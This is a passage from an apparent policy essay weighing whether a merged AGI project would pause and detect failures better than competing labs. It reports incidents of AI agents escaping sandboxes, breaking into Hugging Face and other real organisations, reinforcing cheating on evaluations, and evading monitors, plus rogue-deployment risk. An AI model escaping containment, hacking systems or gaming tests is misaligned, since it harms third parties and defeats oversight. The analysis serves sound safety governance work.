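Alignment research is short of all three. AI labour already works well on problems where results can be scored. Anthropic set nine Claude agents to work in parallel on a problem in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. They were scored on how much they recovered of the performance gap between training under weak supervision and training on correct answers. According to Intelligibberish (2026), the agents recovered 97 percent of the gap in five days, for about $18,000, while two human researchers had recovered 23 percent in seven days. But the high score did not carry over to every new kind of task. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method elsewhere, it recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and only 47 percent in coding.

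In August 2026 Anthropic reported on agents that retrained models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. It chose these partly because many of them have public tests. Anthropic acknowledged that such tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. The study also did not establish whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

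That last check is slow because somebody has to do the further training and then look at the result. Several other checks are slow because the result takes time to appear. If an AI is supposed to pursue a plan over a year, a short test can't fully replace a year-long one. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary training turned out to produce models that secretly work against their developers, researchers might have to repeat the most expensive stage of training many times in different ways. A project with no deadline and plenty of chips would do all of this better than a company in a hurry.

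Conceptual checks are also slow because nobody knows when they are finished. Before deploying a powerful model, a developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Somebody has to judge whether the experiments together support that conclusion. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety cases even if none of them intended harm. Training rewards the agents for work that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. The agents' results may also share errors, which would make their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

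Extra time helps less when reviewers share an assumption, because they can argue for a year without questioning it. Someone from a different school of thought might object in the first meeting. So what is scarce depends on the kind of check. Experiments mostly need time and computing power, while interpreting the results needs people who think differently.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic about the difficult judgements. In *Alignment is not solved*, he concedes that hard-to-evaluate tasks, such as choosing worthwhile experiments, might become a bottleneck, but he argues that AI researchers could compensate by trying many things, filtering the results and repeatedly replicating the interesting ones. This would work well for findings that an experiment can confirm. It would be less useful for catching an error in the reasoning from those findings to the conclusion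 that a system is safe, because repeating the experiment wouldn't test that reasoning. Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic, because he expects that building a safe automated researcher will mostly take experimental work, and that the researcher could then help with the conceptual work.

### Pooling the experts

There are so few alignment experts that duplicated work matters. A reply to *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. If companies hide their results, several of these people may spend months on a method that a competitor has already found useless. A merged project could assign them to other work. It could also free engineers who now build nearly identical training systems for rival companies, and retrain some of them for safety work. The gain from retraining engineers might be larger, since many more people work on capabilities than on alignment.

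Some repetition is worth keeping, however, because a second team that independently reaches the same result gives some assurance that the first was not mistaken. Trammell is right that a repeated result has little value as a discovery, but a manager who removed every overlap to save money would also remove that assurance.

Larger groups also spend more effort keeping one another informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 40 people form 780. Managers avoid most of those conversations by dividing the work into parts with clear boundaries. That was easy for a proof made of separate theorems, but much harder when researchers don't yet agree on what the parts of the problem are.

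Does size also make researchers less original? The best-known evidence that it does comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2019 under a slightly different title. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects with a measure called the disruption index. For a given paper, it counts three groups of later papers:

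- F is the number that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those works.
- R is the number that cite at least one of those works but not the paper.

The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R). It is high when later researchers cite the new paper and stop citing its predecessors, which suggests that the paper changed the direction of research. Disruption fell by 70 percent as teams grew from one member to fifty. Papers from large teams got slightly more citations, but mostly for developing recent and popular ideas. About two thirds of the decline in disruption remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' papers from teams of different sizes, controlling for content.

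They also found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggested that cautious reviewers might be responsible, or that the teams felt bound to the plan they had submitted. This is more relevant to a government-run AGI project than the average effect of team size, because it implies that splitting staff into small groups would not be enough if every group needed approval from the same cautious funder.

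Later work has challenged the measure. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen and colleagues, 2024) found that disruption rose very slightly with team size after allowing for changes in citation habits. The difference between a team of two and a team of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which the paper described as noise. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) defended the original result, arguing that the critics had counted only five years of citations, while small teams' work often takes a decade or more to have its effect. When citations were counted over ten years or more, the small-team advantage returned.

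Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, then identified a flaw in the index itself. Larger teams cite more works, and a longer reference list automatically lowers the score. A hypothetical paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12 scores 0.2. If it had also cited a dozen other relevant works, some of the papers in F would have moved to B, and R would have grown. With F = 3, B = 5 and R = 32, the same discovery would score −0.05.

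When Huang and Xie made the lengths of the reference lists comparable, disruption rose with team size. This held even when they counted 30 years of citations, so slow recognition does not explain the rise. Their new index scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. It ranks a recognised breakthrough, such as a Nobel Prize-winning paper, above an ordinary paper at least 94 percent of the time, while the old index does so 26 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the prize or list. By the new index, average disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

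Huang and Xie do not claim that adding people makes a team more original, since large teams may have better resources or choose different topics. Still, their result removes most of the support for the view that large teams are bad at new ideas. Neither side's data settle the question about AGI, because they cover the number of authors on a paper rather than the size of an organisation. A merged project with thousands of staff could consist of many teams of five, and several companies could each have teams of fifty. If a project's ideas were narrow, the cause would be shared managers, methods and incentives, which author counts don't measure.

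AI may also be changing how many people a research team needs. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie notes that AI is generally associated with larger teams, yet individual mathematicians working with AI now produce research-grade results. In his model, teams first grow because AI makes research cheaper, so a laboratory can do more of it. Later, teams can shrink as AI takes over their members' tasks. If alignment research follows the same pattern, gathering hundreds of human experts would matter less over time. A project would still benefit from people with differing views, but a few dozen might be enough.

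A merged project would have the most trouble recruiting those people. *PSA* lists the groups that work most directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and most of them are outside the frontier companies: the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced organisation called Sequent, and scattered academics and independent researchers. The list is disputed, since many people inside the companies consider their work direct too. But merging the companies would not bring in the outsiders, and some would probably refuse to join. Soares believes that many employees of the leading laboratories do more harm than good by helping AI to advance, and someone who thinks that about OpenAI is unlikely to approve more of a larger OpenAI with government backing.

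Other researchers might join and then be unable to pursue an idea that the leadership disliked. Today they can leave and found a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. Trammell notes that AIs doing research, unlike human researchers, will presumably not be tempted to leave, and that in some growth models this is a great advantage for technological progress. It is partly a loss for error correction, because people who leave over a disagreement take the rejected idea somewhere that can test it. A monopoly would keep its dissenters' skills only if it gave them computing power for work that its leaders thought mistaken.

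## Would a single project be better able to stop?

Slow checks are useful only if the developer waits for the results, and a developer that finds a serious fault during training may have to stop work on its best models until it fixes it. Advocates of a single project expect it to stop more readily than a company would, because a developer that is far enough ahead can pause for a while without losing its lead.

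### How long a lead lasts

Suppose an American developer is three months ahead of its closest domestic rival and nine months ahead of its closest foreign one. If it pauses, the domestic rival catches up after three months. The developer could pause for longer, but another company would then be building the more dangerous systems, so waiting would achieve much less. If the two American companies merge, the combined project can pause for nine months before anyone catches up, provided the foreign rival doesn't speed up.

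The merger has to include every close competitor. If a third American company were four months behind and stayed outside, merging the other two would add only one month to the lead.

A developer can also slow down without stopping. A lead of L months, measured in work at today's pace, lasts L/(g − f) months if the leader works at a fraction f of that pace and the rival at g times it. With a nine-month lead over a rival working at today's pace, the developer can stop completely for nine months or work at half speed for 18. If the foreign rival reacts to the merger by working 50 percent faster, a complete stop can last only six months. If the rival triples its pace, the limit is three months, the same as before the merger.

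Theft could end the lead much faster. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to make the model weights harder to steal, but also to make China try harder to steal them.

Each pause uses up part of a project's lead over its rivals. If a project with a nine-month lead spends four months on a fault in one model, it has five left for the next. The ban on outside training in MacAskill's Forethought proposal would remove this limit, as long as countries outside the agreement were far behind or chose to comply. He values short pauses during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. One reason to wait until then is that AI systems able to do research would provide much more labour for safety work. MacAskill thinks that such systems would be usable even if they were imperfectly aligned, because people could control roughly human-level AIs or pay them.

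### Hurrying first and slowing down later

The AI Futures Project uses the labels A to D for four ways in which AGI development might go. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post that most of the group's staff tentatively agree with, explains them. Plan A is an international agreement to slow down, and plan D is an unrestrained race led by a company that isn't worried about alignment. The other two depend on spending a lead:

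- In plan B, the US government backs the effort without a strong international agreement. It builds a lead of at least a year and the most capable AGIs that people can still control, then "burns" the lead on automated alignment research. It works with willing AGI projects and sabotages uncooperative ones, such as Chinese projects.
- In plan C, the government does little. One or more companies that are somewhat worried about alignment gather as much computing power as they can, move fast, and spend the time they have gained on alignment later.

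Nine months is too short for plan B. If pooled computing power made the merged project 25 percent faster, a year at the new pace would add the missing three months to its lead, assuming China's pace didn't change. But China would still reach a dangerous level of capability on the same day. Suppose that level is 15 months away for the Americans at their old pace, and therefore 24 months away for China. At the faster pace, the Americans would get there in month 12 instead of month 15, so they could wait 12 months instead of nine before China got there in month 24.

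Hurrying therefore gives the project three fewer months early on and three more near the end. This helps if MacAskill is right about the value of research done with advanced AI, but it hurts if alignment needs slow theoretical work that could have started earlier. The project also gains the later months only if it actually slows down at the end.

Marsh prefers plan B to plan C because, without government oversight, at least one laboratory would very probably rush towards misaligned superintelligence. But he considers plan A much better than either. Sabotage, the part of plan B that could delay China, might start a world war. It is also unclear what the United States would do when its lead ran out. It could try to impose its will on China, hand control to AI systems that might be misaligned, or seek a deal in worse conditions than before. A pause that depends on a lead has to end when the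 rival catches up, even if the researchers haven't solved the problem.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 while competing with several other companies. It first paused because of the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

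OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a partial stop. Immediately after the break-in, the company halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the two weeks ended. Smaller training runs continued, partly to gather evidence about whether the models were aligned.

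OpenAI said the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. A new rule gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false, and otherwise they should pause the activity. The rule depends on noticing trouble. The monitors examine the model's written reasoning, among other things, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that such reasoning doesn't always reveal a model's real goals.

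While OpenAI paused, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI evidently had no promise that its rivals would pause too.

The second pause began on 20 September. An AI agent training on a search task with a stored copy of the web was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to halt all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the repair, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to a different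 problem, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's incident report linked the pause to the 20 September escape.

In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, the company no longer had a sound argument that the training was safe, so it stopped. This is a good use of a safety case, because people who write down their assumptions know in advance what sort of discovery should make them stop.

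On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* carried the news). It later gave 1 October as the end of the pause. By November it had made further changes, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) described:

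- Teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the training environment, to test it.
- If a model reaches the internet, the system pauses the work automatically.
- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases.

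### What competitors can and can't stop

A company in a race can clearly stop at least some of the time. OpenAI paused twice in three months without any law requiring it to, even though it lost something by doing so. During at least one of the pauses, a close rival said it saw no need to stop.

However, the pauses were short, at two weeks and 11 days. Together they would use up just over a quarter of a three-month lead even if all progress had stopped, and much of the work continued in August. The August pause can't have done great commercial damage, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing it (Axios). In Gan's model of the race, the delay that would minimise harm is more than four years. Nobody has seen a leading company stop for even six months with a rival close behind, so the evidence from 2026 has little bearing on pauses as long as advocates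 of consolidation have in mind.

OpenAI also mostly knew what it had to repair. Engineers can identify a gap in a network filter and test whether they have fixed it, and managers can tell investors roughly when work will resume. Stopping would be much harder if a company only suspected that a model was hiding its goals and no test could settle the matter. OpenAI's decision to keep its largest run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment is closer to this harder case, and is probably the most encouraging part of the record.

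The best remaining argument for a merger is that one company's pause doesn't stop the others. When the fault is in OpenAI's own network, Anthropic has little reason to stop too. But if researchers discovered that a training method used by every laboratory produced deceptive models, a pause by OpenAI would remove only one source of danger. A single project could stop all the frontier training it controlled with one decision. A law that bound every company could have a similar effect.

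While OpenAI was paused, customers and government agencies could still use other companies' newest models. If a monopoly had to withdraw its best model, they would have no substitute, so its leaders would face more pressure to restart early.

### Rules for stopping

A developer that is willing to stop also needs a switch that works, someone with the authority to use it, and enough of a lead for the pause to be worthwhile. A merger supplies only the lead. According to TechSpot's headline, OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident, and the same failure could just as easily have happened in a monopoly. By November OpenAI had a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Output from frontier research models also stops if that system becomes unavailable, so a broken switch should now halt the work.

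Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 design for a government project contains the most detailed rules on authority. It first sets thresholds, which are capabilities so dangerous that work must stop until there are effective safeguards. Staff would look for these capabilities with "limit evals", which are demanding tests of whether a model could, for example, guide an amateur through designing and deploying a bioweapon. Under the design, work should also pause if it becomes clear that nobody can develop reliable tests in time.

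Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run, however junior they were. The halt would then go through these steps:

1. The staff member tells a single point of contact, a senior colleague who carries out the halt. This colleague has no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within about an hour, the staff member sends a justification to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams.
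3. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes within several more hours to the board and a senior government official.
4. If nobody has resolved the concern by then, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the pause.

The president could also order an immediate halt, but only through the person on duty, because the data centres would have no outside network connection. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that an insider could use a false alarm to sabotage the project. Allowing junior staff only to request a pause would reduce this risk, but a fast-moving model might then do harm while somebody considered the request.

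The board would also have to approve each model before the main training run, before further training, before internal use, and before the model received any new permissions. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, and the project could proceed only if a supermajority approved. On a nine-member board with a two-thirds rule, for instance, four members could block a model. The team would also need to present a safety case before resuming training after a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write watertight safety cases for very advanced models before those models can be trained, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

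Separate companies could adopt nearly all of this. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Toyota as one precedent, which has many competitors and lets any worker on the production line pull a cord to stop it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule and its reviews between stages are partial versions of the same ideas. The claimed advantage of a single project is that it would keep to its thresholds. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it, and a project without rivals would not need such an exception.

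A government running a single project could still relax the thresholds if it feared China, and no domestic competitor would be there to draw attention to the change. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board's decisions legal force, which would make the rules harder to relax quietly. The shared kill switches in MacAskill's international project would spread the power to stop more widely, but he suspects that the United States wouldn't accept them. In a weaker version that he considers more acceptable, each founding country could destroy only its own share of the chips, so no smaller country could stop the whole project alone.

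### A project founded to beat China

Even a larger lead doesn't help if politicians won't use it to pause, which is why Hadshar and Davidson worried in their Forethought note about a merger justified as the way to beat China. Pausing such a project would look like failing at its main purpose. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal is open to this objection.

The government's attitude to China would also affect separate companies. Bessent, the Treasury secretary who said that American developers couldn't pause, added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios). He was talking about an industry of competing firms. But OpenAI had paused in August without needing the Treasury's approval, and it paused again without it less than two weeks after he spoke. In a government project, people with his view might decide whether to pause.

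Doubt about the size of the lead would make officials more reluctant to pause. The example assumes a known lead of nine months, but real officials would have only an estimate from intelligence agencies. If the estimate ran from three months to 15, an official determined not to lose would plan for three, and the merger would not have lengthened the pause. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a geopolitics division to track adversaries' progress, which might narrow the range.

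How much this matters depends on how long a pause has to be. Suppose a company with a three-month lead is 80 percent likely to stop when the evidence calls for it, and a merged project with a nine-month lead is only 40 percent likely to. If a fault takes two months to repair, the separate company is more likely to fix it before a rival catches up. If the repair takes six months, a rival catches up with the company halfway through, and only the merged project has enough time to finish, though it is still only 40 percent likely to stop.

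A different founding purpose would change the odds of a single project stopping. Hastings-Woodhouse regards staying ahead of authoritarian states as a key national goal, but wants the project's leaders to be free from the start to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they find strong evidence that they can't do it safely. Leaders could use that freedom more easily if the politicians who created the project had told the public about it at the outset.

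## Would pooling data, incident records and model access reveal more failures?

Advocates of a single AGI project expect its developers to notice more faults because they would have access to every model and incident record.

### How many tasks it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous once in a million tasks, at random. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is 0.999999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent after about three million tasks. A tester therefore needs to run about that many to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. More generally, if a rare failure happens once every N tasks on average, the tester needs about 3N tasks.

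Now suppose three companies each run a million tasks. If one sighting is enough, merging their records doesn't change the chance that somebody sees the failure, which is 95 percent either way. But engineers who see an AI do something odd once may put it down to a glitch. Say they recognise a pattern only after three sightings. A pool of three million tasks contains three failures on average. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events, gives the chance of at least three as 1 − e⁻³(1 + 3 + 3²/2), or about 58 percent. (Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the enmity of the race model.)

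Each company would see one failure on average in its million tasks. Its chance of seeing at least three is 1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1²/2), about 8 percent, and the chance that at least one of the three companies does is 1 − 0.92³, about 22 percent.

These figures assume that all three companies' systems share the failure at the same rate. If only one company's model has it, the other two million tasks contain no examples, and the pool has the same 8 percent chance of containing three sightings as that company's own record. Pooling could also hide the fault, because an analyst who averaged over all the models would see a failure rate of one in three million instead of one in a million. The companies' models probably share some faults but not others. A merged project that used one model for everything would meet the assumption, but only because all its users would be exposed to the same fault.

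The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If monitors miss half of them, the pool yields 1.5 sightings on average and the chance of at least three falls to 19 percent, slightly below the chance for three separate companies that miss nothing. So reading the records properly can matter as much as combining them. Companies could also combine their records without merging. If they reported every failure to a shared database, its analysts would have the same 58 percent chance as a merged project's staff.

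### What developers could share

Incident reports are the easiest thing to share. They can show that several developers have met the same fault, but they rarely explain why it arose.

To find the cause of a failure, investigators usually need training records. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a growing rate of elaborate cheating during that run, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code. Training had then reinforced the cheating. An outsider who knew only about the break-in could have guessed this but not confirmed it. Training records don't always supply an answer, though. Anthropic searched its models and training data for the origin of a different fault and found no single cause.

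Developers also have intermediate models, which are copies saved during training, and research models they never release. Testing these can show when a behaviour first appeared and reveal a dangerous ability before the public has access to it. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release, so tests of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it.

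Full research access would also let researchers run new experiments. In one security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. To find out whether this belief explained its behaviour, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the targets were real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Someone with just the original transcript might well have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake.

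### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI used the Claude models through a public interface, and the exercise didn't include unreleased models or training records.

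The results were mixed:

- When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the Claude models followed the instructions slightly more reliably than OpenAI's o3, and much more reliably than its other models.
- The Claude models were generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's trained-in safeguards.
- On questions meant to expose invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time. The two OpenAI reasoning models refused less often and made more false statements.
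- In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 behaved best. Opus 4 did worse when OpenAI let it reason before acting.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated scenarios involving misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. None seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that the companies also looked for abilities that could undermine safety tests and human oversight.

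The exercise mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew, since OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. OpenAI did value a few unfamiliar scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. The exercise also gave OpenAI a reason to re-examine its own tests. In one jailbreak test, the automatic grader made errors, and the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for those errors. Finding such errors is useful because a faulty grader can mislead a company about every model it tests.

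But sharing tests has limits. To test how models handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI took prompts that people had found effective when attacking particular models and tried them on other models. The Claude models did well, but they may have had weaknesses of their own that nobody was looking for. A merged project could have searched for those weaknesses with full access to the models, but it might have had only one set of tests. Anthropic's scenarios were new to OpenAI because a separate company had written them.

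### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got much deeper access in 2026. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents working inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without people knowing. The Frontier Risk Report also documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major companies, according to The Decoder. No company could have compiled that list from its own records, so METR had pooled some of the evidence without the companies merging.

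Ajeya Cotra, who helped run the process, described its limits in July 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to work out its argument about risk first, then write questions that were each obviously connected to it. For example, METR asked whether any model's design let it think in something other than ordinary language, and all four companies said no. It couldn't ask the companies to describe their training in detail, although the answers might have suggested better questions.

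The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they had shared. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the material. When Cotra and colleagues could talk to more people, new considerations came up immediately.

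This kind of questionnaire can confirm or rule out a suspicion, but it is a poor way to find a problem that nobody suspects. Adding companies or tasks wouldn't help much, because people would still count only what the questions cover. Cotra would prefer the AI Futures Project's plan for total research transparency, under which almost anyone could look at frontier research, but calls it "a very tall order". As an evaluator, Cotra naturally wants more access, but the complaint is specific and believable.

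This is probably the best evidence that a single project would notice more failures. Its researchers could ask a colleague how a model was trained and follow up on anything odd, without a lawyer checking the reply. But they could do this only if the project let its staff see one another's work, which a government worried about spies might not allow. People outside the project would still have to send in their questions and wait for answers.

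### The Hugging Face break-in

Before the Hugging Face incident, information about earlier failures at OpenAI didn't reach the people who needed it. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the company's security team responded to an outage that agents had caused in an internal system, but the leaders of that response didn't know that the board existed or understand its significance. They made some repairs, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. By 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised OpenAI's technical report as describing several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

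Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack and its staff contained it, still without knowing whose model was responsible. Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct events from more than 17,000 log entries using commercial frontier models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then used GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, so part of the investigation depended on a model that no frontier company could switch off.

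On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. In that statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its later timeline dates the alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff didn't realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure.

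An outsider without access to OpenAI's records noticed the failure before OpenAI did. OpenAI had plenty of data, but its monitors weren't running on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A merged project would have had even more records, but also more teams between which a warning could get lost.

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, five weeks after admitting that its models were involved. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more information, while OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

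### What other developers found when they looked

The disclosure was useful to other companies even without the details. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest of them in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims it had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

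By the sample-size calculation, a record of 141,006 runs has a 95 percent chance of containing a failure that happens once in 47,000 runs. The three incidents involved six runs, or one in every 23,500, so Anthropic already had enough data to see the problem before OpenAI said anything, but hadn't searched for it. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise and hit the same victim, so the six contain less information than six independent failures would.

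Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, a startup that builds and runs security tests for AI companies, had left the connection open. Meta then reported that one of its models, told to attack a fictitious company during tests with Irregular, had broken into a real one with the same name. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had made a very similar mistake. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. These incidents must have been separate from the Hugging Face break-in, which started in OpenAI's own systems.

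The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) described the cases as a single point of failure. Pooled incident reports are very good at exposing such faults, because each company saw only its own incident and the common cause became obvious once they compared suppliers. If Anthropic had noticed its earliest case and warned the others, Irregular might have closed the connection months sooner.

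These cases also show that pooling can hide differences between models. The companies shared a faulty test environment, but their models reacted to it differently. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, whereas an internal Anthropic research model stopped when it realised this. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran it. Counting all the incidents together would reveal much more about Irregular's security than about how any particular model behaves.

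*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose until September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing. Until then, Google had been one of the last AI developers without a disclosed security lapse. Voluntary reporting eventually reached most of the industry, but it took two months.

No law had clearly required OpenAI to start this process. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", defined the same way in all three states. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke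 it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is hard to know whether an incident meets those conditions before someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to make that investigation possible. A California official said at a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Even a compulsory report might not have helped other developers much. Arnold and Llerena say the laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. California's law, as reproduced by CounselStack, also exempts the reports from public records requests, so a researcher at another company couldn't get one that way.

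### Who may read the record

Someone still has to interpret the records, and developers have reasons to prefer some interpretations to others. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, after the experiments on Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and its behavior reckless. It added that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic attributed the July judgment to its hurry to publish, which is plausible, but that judgment was also more favorable to the company.

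Anthropic corrected another mistake because it was preparing to show files to an outside group. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that its earlier search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no other case as serious. AI reviewers make such large searches possible, but they can make the same errors as the models they review. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

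OpenAI also brought in outsiders, including the security company CrowdStrike. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices studying why the agents had behaved as they did. METR describes the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The earlier incidents in training were out of scope, so METR didn't examine how the company had handled the warnings in May.

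OpenAI was forthcoming within those limits. It twice invited the investigators back, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. METR also stated that no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. But it acknowledged in a footnote that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stood by its findings, though an investigator who needs the developer's goodwill to be invited again has some stake in what the investigation finds.

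A monopoly would make that problem worse. METR now works with several companies, so it can compare their answers, and a company that refuses access looks bad beside the others. A single project could refuse without being compared to anyone, and could cite national security. Cotra, like Hadshar and Davidson, values scrutiny from competitors. After a merger, the competitors' researchers would be colleagues whose careers depended on the project's success.

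A single project could give an independent investigator far more access than METR has had, including every frontier model and every training record in one place. This would improve on the present arrangement only if the investigator had a right to inspect them and publish findings that the project's leaders couldn't revoke after an embarrassing report.

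## Would secrecy undo the benefit of shared information?

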